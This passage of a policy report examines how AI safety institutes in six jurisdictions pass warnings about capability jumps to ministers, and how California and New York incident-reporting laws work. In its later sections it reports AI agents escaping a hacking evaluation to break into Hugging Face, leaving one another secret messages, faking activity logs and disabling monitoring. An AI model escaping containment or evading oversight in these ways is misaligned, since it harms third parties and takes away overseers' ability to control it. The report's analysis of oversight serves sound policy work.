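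Findings can also reach other federal agencies through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce that the Commerce Department set up in November 2024 and CAISI oversees. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The taskforce is meant to respond quickly, and its tests cover cyber security, biology and chemical weapons.

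If a test showed that a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, the TRAINS member from the National Institutes of Health could tell that agency's head, who answers to the Health Secretary. The person in charge of preparing for an outbreak might then hear about the result before Lutnick does. The membership of TRAINS is documented, but this reporting route is an inference, and there appears to be no public rule on what members must tell their own agencies.

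The NSA has the shortest formal reporting line for findings about hacking. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the agency's director answers to the Secretary of War, the title President Trump's June order uses for the Defense Secretary. The NSA also belongs to the intelligence community under Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force and reports to the President. Clayton could therefore hear of an NSA result through a single post.

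### The European Union: one commissioner and 27 governments

Under its founding decision, the AI Office is part of the European Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, DG CNECT. The head of the Office reports to the director-general, who reports to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen.

National governments, not commissioners, decide whether to order a hospital to repair its software or send police to guard a power station, so a warning also has to reach as many as 27 governments. The formal channel is the AI Board. A country's representative there may work in an economy or digital ministry and would still have to pass the warning to the health or interior minister. The warning therefore goes through at least two people, the head of the Office and the representative, before it reaches any national minister.

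The AI Act gives the Office no reporting line to any intelligence service. Article 2 leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on what a system is for, so the Office can still test whether a commercial chatbot can break into a computer network. But if the Office discovered that a model could help foreign agents attack a railway, it would have to rely on Board members or personal contacts to alert the right agency. An agency that caught spies using such a model wouldn't have to tell the Office.

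### Japan, South Korea and Canada

The head of the Japanese institute reports to the head of the IPA, the public agency that hosts the institute, and the economy minister supervises the IPA. A finding therefore passes through both heads before it reaches the minister. A council of ministries also helps steer the institute, and its members include the defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat, which serves the Prime Minister. Security officials could hear of a finding there, though no published rule seems to require the institute to raise one. The Prime Minister can also request a finding through the AI strategic headquarters, which may question the head of the IPA.

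South Korea's institute has the longest formal reporting line. Its head answers to the president of ETRI, the laboratory that hosts it, and a state research council supervises ETRI on the science ministry's behalf. This line has three posts below the science minister, although the ministry probably deals with the institute directly in practice. The institute's findings could also come up at the national AI committee, which the President chairs. The National Intelligence Service, which protects government networks, answers to the President, but no published reporting line seems to connect it to the institute.

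Canada's institute is part of the industry department. Its head probably answers to an assistant deputy minister, who answers to the deputy minister, the department's top official. Since May 2025, Canada has had a separate AI minister as well as an industry minister, which makes it less clear who should receive a warning. The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to GCHQ, could take up a finding about hacking, but it answers to the defence minister. A professor working on a CIFAR grant doesn't report to any of these officials.

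| Body | Posts before a minister | Posts before the head of government | Documented | Inferred or only reported | Nearest security body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2 | 3, or 1 by direct letter | Taskforce to AI minister; the letter | AISI's place under the Taskforce's director general | NCSC |
| US | 1, or 2 with a permanent director | 2, or 3 with a permanent director | NIST and Commerce | Line through White House advisers | NSA, through TRAINS |
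| EU | 2, to a commissioner | No single head of government | Place in DG CNECT | Route from Board members to their ministers | None |
| Japan | 2 | 3 | Institute in IPA; IPA under economy ministry | What the institute passes on | National Security Secretariat |
| South Korea | 3 | 4 | Institute in ETRI | Direct contact with the ministry | National Intelligence Service, no published link |
| Canada | 3 | 4 | Institute in industry department | Posts inside the department | Communications Security Establishment |

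Small differences in these counts can matter, even if each official is fairly careful. Suppose each one passes on a worrying but uncertain finding intact nine times out of ten. The chance that it gets through is then 90% with one official, 81% with two, 73% with three and 66% with four. The nine-in-ten figure is invented for illustration.

### How a finding gets lost

Officials can weaken a finding without lying. An evaluator might write that a model broke into seven of ten practice networks and would probably have managed more with extra time. The institute's summary could reduce this to "improved hacking ability, subject to further testing". A director general with 20 other items to fit on a page might then shorten it to "testing continues", and the minister would see no reason for concern and move on.

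Something similar happened before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. Those officials never told the people making the final decision that the engineers had objected. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

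Summaries can also overstate the evidence. The Butler review found that the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. A minister therefore needs to see the evaluators' own wording, including their doubts.

Some critics of CAISI's new ties to the White House fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, according to ABC News. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it had, now that CAISI has stopped publishing.

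Secrecy can break a reporting line even when everyone in it is honest. If the NSA's classified tests show that a model has crossed the threshold for hacking, a CAISI evaluator without the right clearance can't read the result. That evaluator may have seen odd behaviour in the same model that makes the result more worrying, but nobody would connect the two. TRAINS could help, because it brings people from both agencies into one group. Secrecy can also cause trouble after a warning arrives. For example, a minister may be unable to explain a classified finding to the hospital managers who have to act on it.

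The recipient's other duties can also conflict with acting on a warning. In all six cases, the first minister or commissioner in the reporting line is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. Lutnick's department and Japan's economy ministry, for example, both promote their own country's businesses. Such ministers know the companies well, which may help them understand a warning quickly, but they also have the most to lose if the warning delays a release or makes investors nervous.

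Japan has dealt with this conflict before, in nuclear power. Until 2012 its nuclear safety regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster, a parliamentary inquiry found that the industry had captured its regulators, and the government moved nuclear safety regulation to a new, independent body. An AI safety institute has much less power over companies than a nuclear regulator, so companies have less reason to try to capture it. But a minister who ignores an institute's private warning is also less likely to be found out than one who ignores a nuclear regulator's.

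Reorganisations can leave an institute with nobody to report to. Two weeks after Burnham abolished the science department, MPs complained that the government had not announced ministers' portfolios or explained where the department's staff would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. AISI knew from the first day where it would go, but it may not have known whom to call about a flaw in another department's area.

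### A science, security or central office

A science office suits researchers because they can publish most of their work and collaborate with universities and foreign institutes. Dunlop argues that Britain's science department could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy, but concedes that the department struggled at first to influence the rest of government. That is a serious weakness for a body that issues warnings, because other ministers are responsible for the hospitals, banks and power stations that need protecting.

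Security agencies have cleared staff, secure computers and long experience alerting leaders at any hour. But they share little with the public, and under Trump's June order the NSA tests models only for hacking. Rajeev Gupta of the insurance company Cowbell also told SecureWorld that it's uncertain whether any agency has enough experts to keep up with new models. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger CAISI as a compromise. It would stay in the Commerce Department but have its own high-security computing facilities.

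A central office is best placed to get departments to act. On 30 November, after an attack on the welfare department that he suspected AI tools had enabled, Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, which a science minister could only have requested. Some people also expect CAISI to gain prominence, and perhaps money, by moving closer to the President. The drawbacks are political pressure and instability, since a new leader may have no interest in a predecessor's favourite unit. Dunlop also points out that the Government Digital Service struggled to change other departments even when it was part of the Cabinet Office.

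The evaluators probably fit best in a science body with secure facilities, as long as its head has direct access to the head of government. An institute can have that access without moving to the centre of government. Japan's weather agency is part of the transport ministry, but the law requires its Director-General to report the risk of a great earthquake to the Prime Minister.

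## What the renamings of 2025 changed in what is watched

An institute is unlikely to find a danger it isn't looking for. Within four months in 2025, Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, and critics concluded that the institutes would watch for fewer dangers. Fortune (2025) reported that the British institute would no longer focus on social issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation by AI. Official texts from before and after the changes partly support the critics, more so for the American institute than for the British one.

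### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The letter differs from the 2023 founding paper as follows:

- Dropped: bias, which the founding paper had listed among the institute's first subjects for testing. Kyle also ruled out freedom of speech, but that had never been on the list.
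- Added: a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.
- Continued: research on hacking, on chemical and biological weapons, and on loss of control. Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the government could not afford to ignore them.

The additions had partial precedents in 2023, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to draw on defence experts and to test whether models could help cyber-criminals.

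The government gave conflicting accounts of how much had changed. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted Kyle as promising that the institute's work "won't change". Ten months later, AISI's director described a shift to a "clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

The new name poorly describes what the institute does. The founding paper defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attackers, and "AI safety" as preventing any harm from AI, including psychological, social and economic harm. By those definitions, testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is safety work.

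Fortune's report was right about bias but not about disinformation, which neither the letter nor the press release mentions. In May 2025 the institute set out six areas of risk in *Our Research Agenda*: hacking, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, influence on people, and "societal resilience". The last, which the institute described as new for 2025, covers people's overreliance on AI, markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact, and economic damage from changes in the labour market. Privacy, which was on the 2023 list, has no area of its own.

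### The United States, June 2025

The American institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on an early draft of the announcement, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead.

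Howard Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The table compares the tasks in that statement with those in the department's announcement of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's founding, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023).

| | November 2023 | June 2025 |
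|---|---|---|
| Risks to evaluate | "Emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing; proving whether content is AI-generated | Security; voluntary standards for industry |
| Foreign AI systems | No task listed | Their capabilities, adoption, hidden backdoors and use for foreign influence |
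| Work abroad | Coordinate with similar institutes in allied countries | Represent US interests and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" |

The 2025 text is narrower on harms to individuals and society. In 2024 the institute worked on a range of risks that included public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). Lutnick's statement mentions neither. It also omits autonomous behaviour, which President Biden had told the institute to test for in his October 2024 memorandum, although the statement's use of "such as" does not rule it out.

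The narrowing began before the institute was renamed. Earlier in 2025, NIST told outside scientists who worked with the institute to remove references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

Commentators disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. Carvao (2025) saw a move away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. MacKenzie thought the core mission stayed the same. MacKenzie is right about tests for hacking and weapons, which both administrations wanted. Carvao's reading fits the rest of the statement better, because it adds tasks on foreign competition and drops the reference to emerging risks.

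NIST kept this wording after the autumn 2026 renaming, apart from writing "SI" for "AI".

### Whether a risk must be demonstrated before anyone watches it

The centre doesn't have to wait until an AI system has hurt somebody before treating a risk as "demonstrable". A demonstrable risk is one that someone could show, whether or not anyone has, and a laboratory test can show that a model is able to attack a network. The same paragraph also tasks the centre with evaluating capabilities that "may pose risks to national security".

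Even so, the word "demonstrable" could discourage early work. Suppose an evaluator asks for six months to build a test of whether models can copy themselves to other computers. If today's models nearly always fail at this, a manager could reply that the risk isn't demonstrable and that the money should go to tests of hacking ability. The evaluator would have had a better answer under the 2023 phrase, "emerging AI risks".

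The centre could lose the kind of early warning that Britain's AI Security Institute got from its self-replication tests. The institute's Trends Report found that models' success rate on these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though the institute had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. If it had waited for such an attempt before building the tests, the attempt itself might have been the first sign of the ability. It could then have reconstructed the earlier trend only if companies still let it run their old models.

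AISI is also trying to predict what new models will be able to do before it tests them, using their design and the results of earlier models. Such predictions are very useful for early warning, and they necessarily concern abilities that nobody can demonstrate yet.

The argument for "demonstrable" is that it keeps an institute from spending time on speculation. A minister who receives a warning needs evidence, and ICD 191 likewise requires "credible and specific information" before an intelligence agency must warn anyone. But ICD 191 applies that test only to the duty to warn and doesn't use it to limit what an agency may look for. A drafter could do the same here by moving "demonstrable" from the list of things to watch to the trigger for a warning.

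### The international network, December 2025

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) listed research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development as priorities. Members planned to share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate". Sharing results might have passed a warning from one country to another, but no member had to send one.

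In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement mentions trust, adoption and measurement but does not use the word "risk", whereas the 2024 mission statement had committed members to a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations".

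The network's work since then has matched its new name. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first good-practice guide for outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. These subjects matter for warnings because a Japanese official can't judge an alarming British score without knowing how the testers got it.

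In advice published alongside the guide, France's institute recommends that evaluators with little time first work out which decision a test will inform, who will make that decision, and which results would change what happens next. The same advice would help anyone drafting a duty to warn. The Bank of England's duty to warn the Treasury is based on a similar idea.

### What the institutes published afterwards

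An institute may not do everything in its remit, so its published work is a useful check. The blog list in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* has 25 posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from then until 26 October 2026. The table sorts these posts by main subject, based on their titles and summaries. Classifying borderline posts differently could change a figure by one or two.

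| Main subject | Before (12 months) | After (20 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour and loss of control | 2 | 18 |
| Hacking and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Influence on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse | 0 | 3 |
| Biology, chemistry and other science | 1 | 2 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| Methods, safeguards, partnerships and news | 19 | 32 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

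The institute's founding paper included bias, but none of its posts in the year before Kyle dropped the subject were mainly about it. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the time of the renaming that the focus had been on security "from the start". That was a fair description of the institute's published work, though not of its official scope.

The share of posts on social subjects rose slightly, from 8% to 11%. AISI studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, surveyed what people use AI agents for, and ran a pilot on AI and productivity at work. It also published a study with more than 76,000 participants in *Science* on how AI persuades people.

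The share of posts about loss of control rose the most, from 8% to 25%. The renaming probably didn't cause most of this increase, because models became more capable over the same period and some posts describe incidents that AISI had to investigate. Its directors' letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026 was about self-improving AI, so they could still warn about risks other than crime and espionage with "security" in the institute's name.

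The counts don't show how the institute divides its staff or what it tells ministers in private. AISI writes in its research agenda that it can't publish the full scope of its work because the work is sensitive. It also leaves out the details of its research on dangerous science, so two posts on biology may represent a large programme.

The American centre's published tests changed more sharply. The joint tests the two institutes published in late 2024 were of American models. All the model assessments NIST has listed since the renaming are of Chinese models. They include two rounds on DeepSeek's models, two on Z.ai's and a joint British-American test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. CAISI also evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025.

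Some of these assessments also compare countries. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Cost and adoption matter to a trade department, but they are of little use in judging how dangerous a model is.

The centre may well be testing American models without publishing the results. But in 2026, the public government findings on the hacking abilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were on AISI's website, not NIST's.

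The centre's guidance covers more than Lutnick's three examples. Its research blog discusses models that cheat on evaluations, and since the autumn the centre has published key practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. Those incidents could include a model breaking out of its test environment, which is a loss-of-control problem even if the centre calls it something else.

### Slow harms and severe ones

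The case for a narrower focus is strongest for severe dangers. AISI's criminal misuse team works directly with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing and can act on the team's findings. Beaumont reports that in 2025 AISI also ran exercises with national security partners and other parts of government to help them prepare for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. An official who has rehearsed a response to an AI-assisted cyberattack is more likely to understand a warning about one.

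Testing Chinese models is also useful for a reason unrelated to trade. Developers often release these models as open weights, which anyone can download and no government can recall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 22 days after the model's release, found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. AISI put the gap in hacking ability between leading open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. When a new American model shows a dangerous hacking ability, a minister can use these findings to estimate how long hospitals have before criminals can download something similar.

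The institutes can sometimes report before a model's weights can be downloaded. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written while the weights were still unpublished, the two institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the best models at hacking. A reassuring result like this is useful too, because it lets officials save emergency measures for a model that needs them.

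Critics of the British change worry about the institute's new partners. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It warned that such systems have cyber weaknesses that could threaten national security. If AISI's partners come to depend on a model, the institute's evaluators may find it harder to tell them that the model is unsafe.

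The narrower focus does more harm to the monitoring of slow problems. Kyle's letter moved work on bias to other programmes in his department, which fund ways to reduce discrimination and promote the responsible use of AI. The letter doesn't say that these programmes would test frontier models before release, as AISI does. The Prime Minister has since broken up the department. If a new model judged job applicants unfairly, the problem might now go unnoticed until thousands of employers were using the model.

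A broader scope wouldn't necessarily produce an urgent warning about such harms. AISI found that more than a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that users of one companion app described symptoms of withdrawal during outages. Dependence builds up over years, so no single release or test result shows when to alert a minister. Regular public reports suit it better than a duty to warn, and AISI has kept publishing on the subject.

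But some social harms can arrive suddenly. A new model might be far more persuasive than the last one and come out a month before an election. AISI would have a reasonable chance of noticing, because it still studies influence on people. CAISI's tasks cover "malign foreign influence" only from adversaries' systems, so an unusually persuasive American chatbot would match none of the examples in its remit.

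## What developers tell the institutes before release

An institute can warn ministers only about what it has seen, and before a model's release it usually sees only what the developer chooses to show it. AISI and CAISI get access to models through voluntary agreements. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report certain dangers, but the reports go to state offices whose job isn't to test models.

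### The testing agreements

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) access grew out of a pledge that leading companies made in 2023. AISI says it tests leading systems both before and after launch. The British government doesn't appear to have published the terms, so outsiders can't tell how many days AISI gets with a model or which version it receives. Even so, by May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

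In return, AISI works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, so a developer that shares a model early can fix its weaknesses before criminals find them.

The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute, now called CAISI, later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's directives, according to UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). On 5 May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

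*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that month that the administration had not disclosed the details of these agreements, but NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the access in general terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, and in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Developers also "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions are useful because an ordinary chatbot may refuse to help with a cyberattack, which reveals little about whether it could. Testing a version without safeguards shows evaluators what a criminal could do after getting around them.

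CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST doesn't specify how many evaluations took place before release, how many models they covered or how long each lasted. A single model can go through several evaluations, so the figure can't be compared with the 30 or so models in AISI's Trends Report.

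No published term specifies how much notice developers must give CAISI or AISI. The 30 days in President Trump's June order apply only to models that cross its hacking threshold, and only if the developer agrees. Otherwise, as far as is publicly known, a company could give them a model just four days before releasing it. Evaluators could run their standard tests in that time, but they could hardly design a new one for an ability they hadn't expected.

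### What an institute may pass on

Ministers should be the easiest people for an institute to inform. AISI's staff work for ministers, and NIST lists "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities" among the purposes of the American agreements. A company that signs one should therefore expect senior officials to hear the results. The unpublished terms may still restrict the sharing of some details, such as how the company trained the model.

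The American institute is less certain to share its findings with allies. In 2024 it planned to work closely with its British counterpart when giving OpenAI and Anthropic feedback, and the two have tested models together since. But NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements doesn't mention allied governments, and CAISI could share results from classified tests only with governments cleared to receive them.

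What developers tell the institutes is hardest to share with the public. In the US, the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' confidential business information unless the law authorises it. The UK's AISI dealt with confidentiality in its Trends Report by publishing aggregated results, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains. Readers could see hacking ability rising across the industry without learning which company's model was responsible. This protects developers and tells most readers enough, but a minister deciding whether to ring a company's chief executive needs to know which company it is.

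Better testing methods might ease some of these worries. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods could protect a company's secrets during a test, but officials would still have to decide who may see the result.

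### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in South Korea. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

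Both laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the laws list, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

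Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which in California means any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

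The first three apply only after someone or something has been harmed. Only the fourth could give a government early notice of a dangerous ability, and it excludes deception that happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The table lists the reporting rules. Its entries for New York draw on the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

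| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred, or has facts to support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
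| Risks from internal use (large developers) | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| What the office may pass on | Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| What the office must pass on | Anonymised yearly report to the Governor and Legislature, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly report to the Governor and legislative leaders, from 2028 |

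New York's 72-hour deadline is better designed as well as shorter, because it can start before the developer has reached its own conclusion.

Both offices must review the incident reports they receive from developers, but neither has to tell anyone about an urgent one. California's office "may" send a report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first "strongly consider" risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. New York's office must consider telling the state's attorney general. Both offices must also produce yearly reports, which contain only anonymised, combined information. If a developer reported in February that its model had deceived the people monitoring it, California's office could lawfully wait until the following January to tell the governor, in a report that would not name the company.

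The internal-use summaries are the documents most likely to reveal a capability jump, and California treats them most cautiously. The state office that receives them must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause that lets the office share reports doesn't mention these summaries. Neither law requires anyone to send a report to CAISI.

Federal rules could also reduce what the states learn. California and New York can both let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York would still get copies of the federal reports, but California's provision, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in full, doesn't require copies.

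It is hard to know how many companies have to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that in late January 2026 OpenAI was the only publicly known developer large enough to have to send California the quarterly summaries. xAI was the only other publicly known frontier developer. More companies may have qualified since then, or may have qualified without announcing how much computing power they used.

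### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face attack

The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

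The fourth kind of incident is harder to rule out. The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking. Investigators later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was reportable deception, but would also have to show that it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's definition is very similar, so its shorter reporting deadline might not have helped.

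OpenAI disclosed a clearer example in October. It had discovered that agents deployed inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If OpenAI reported this to the state, the public might never know, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

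### Models already at work inside the company

Checking for a capability jump at release is late, because the company may already have used the model internally for months. The models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI described as more capable than its public model and had not yet released.

Suppose a company starts using a new model for its own research on 1 March. On 10 March its engineers notice that the model can break into the kind of network that hospitals use. They fix nothing, because the model is not yet a product. On 10 June the company gives the model to CAISI, which finds the same ability within a week, and on 1 July the company releases it. Although CAISI worked quickly, ministers hear of the ability three months after the engineers did. By then the company may have used the model to help build a stronger successor, which the warning would not cover.

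The laws would do little to shorten this delay. Nobody has been hurt, so the company would have no incident to report to California. It might mention the ability in its next quarterly summary, perhaps at the end of May, if it had assessed the catastrophic risks from internal use. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new model, but only by the time they "deploy" it, which means making it available to a third party for use, so internal use doesn't count. The EU would probably know that the model existed, but not what the engineers had found, and South Korea might receive the safety documents only after the release.

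SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safety assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but the developer does not have to report the outcome of that review to any government office at the time.

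Employees may be an institute's quickest source of information. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff for telling the state attorney general or "a federal authority" about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. CAISI is arguably such an authority, so an engineer in the example could contact it in March. But a government would be unwise to rely on one person's willingness to risk a career, even with legal protection.

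CAISI has tested advanced models before their release. An evaluator who sees a model midway through development could warn ministers months earlier than one who sees only the finished product, but the developer decides when CAISI gets access.

### Candour and compulsion

Companies may reveal more to an institute when they help it voluntarily. No American law requires a developer to give CAISI a model without safeguards, but developers often do. Their engineers can also explain an odd result over the phone, which is difficult to require by statute. A company that must report is more likely to have its lawyers write the report, and they may disclose only what the law requires.

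California's dealings with OpenAI lend this some support. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and accused it of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's account of agents disabling their monitoring, which may lead lawyers at other companies to conclude that publishing less is safer.

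But that is mainly an argument against punishing companies for what they report. American aviation law bars regulators from using pilots' confidential safety reports against them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. A government could require AI companies to report while giving them similar protection.

A company can also limit what it discloses voluntarily. After the attack, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. The investigators learned a great deal about the agents but could say much less about OpenAI, and a minister would need to know about both.

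The bigger risk is that an institute loses access, as AISI did for 17 days in September 2026. A change of government can alter the terms, as the renegotiation of the 2024 agreements shows. A company may also fall out with the government that tests its models, as Anthropic did in March 2026, when the White House banned military use of Claude after Anthropic tried to restrict such use. There is no public sign that Anthropic cut CAISI's access in response, but a voluntary agreement would presumably have allowed it to.

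Companies are also most tempted to withdraw when a warning matters most. If a new model is alarmingly better than the last one, an honest test could delay a valuable release or prompt new regulation, while a company risks little by showing evaluators a model that is only slightly better.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way to trust companies to manage their own risks while giving officials the means to check. They want California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November the state recommended wider incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, which would include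 the months of internal use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

Voluntary agreements are probably the better way to get deep technical access, and governments should keep them, but they don't reliably ensure that an institute will see a particular model in time. A legal duty suits facts that are easy to state and that a worried company would most want to withhold, such as when it began using a new model internally and whether the model has escaped.

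## How warnings reached ministers in 2026

No AI safety institute has a clear written duty to warn ministers about a capability jump. Several events in 2026 warranted a warning. In April the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and agents in one of AISI's own tests attacked outsiders. On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, that AI might be advancing faster than people's ability to control it.

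| Episode | Date | When an institute knew | When ministers knew | Channel to ministers | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced in the first half of April | AISI by 16 April; first access unknown | UK by 15 April; others unknown | Unknown | Anthropic, then UK ministers |
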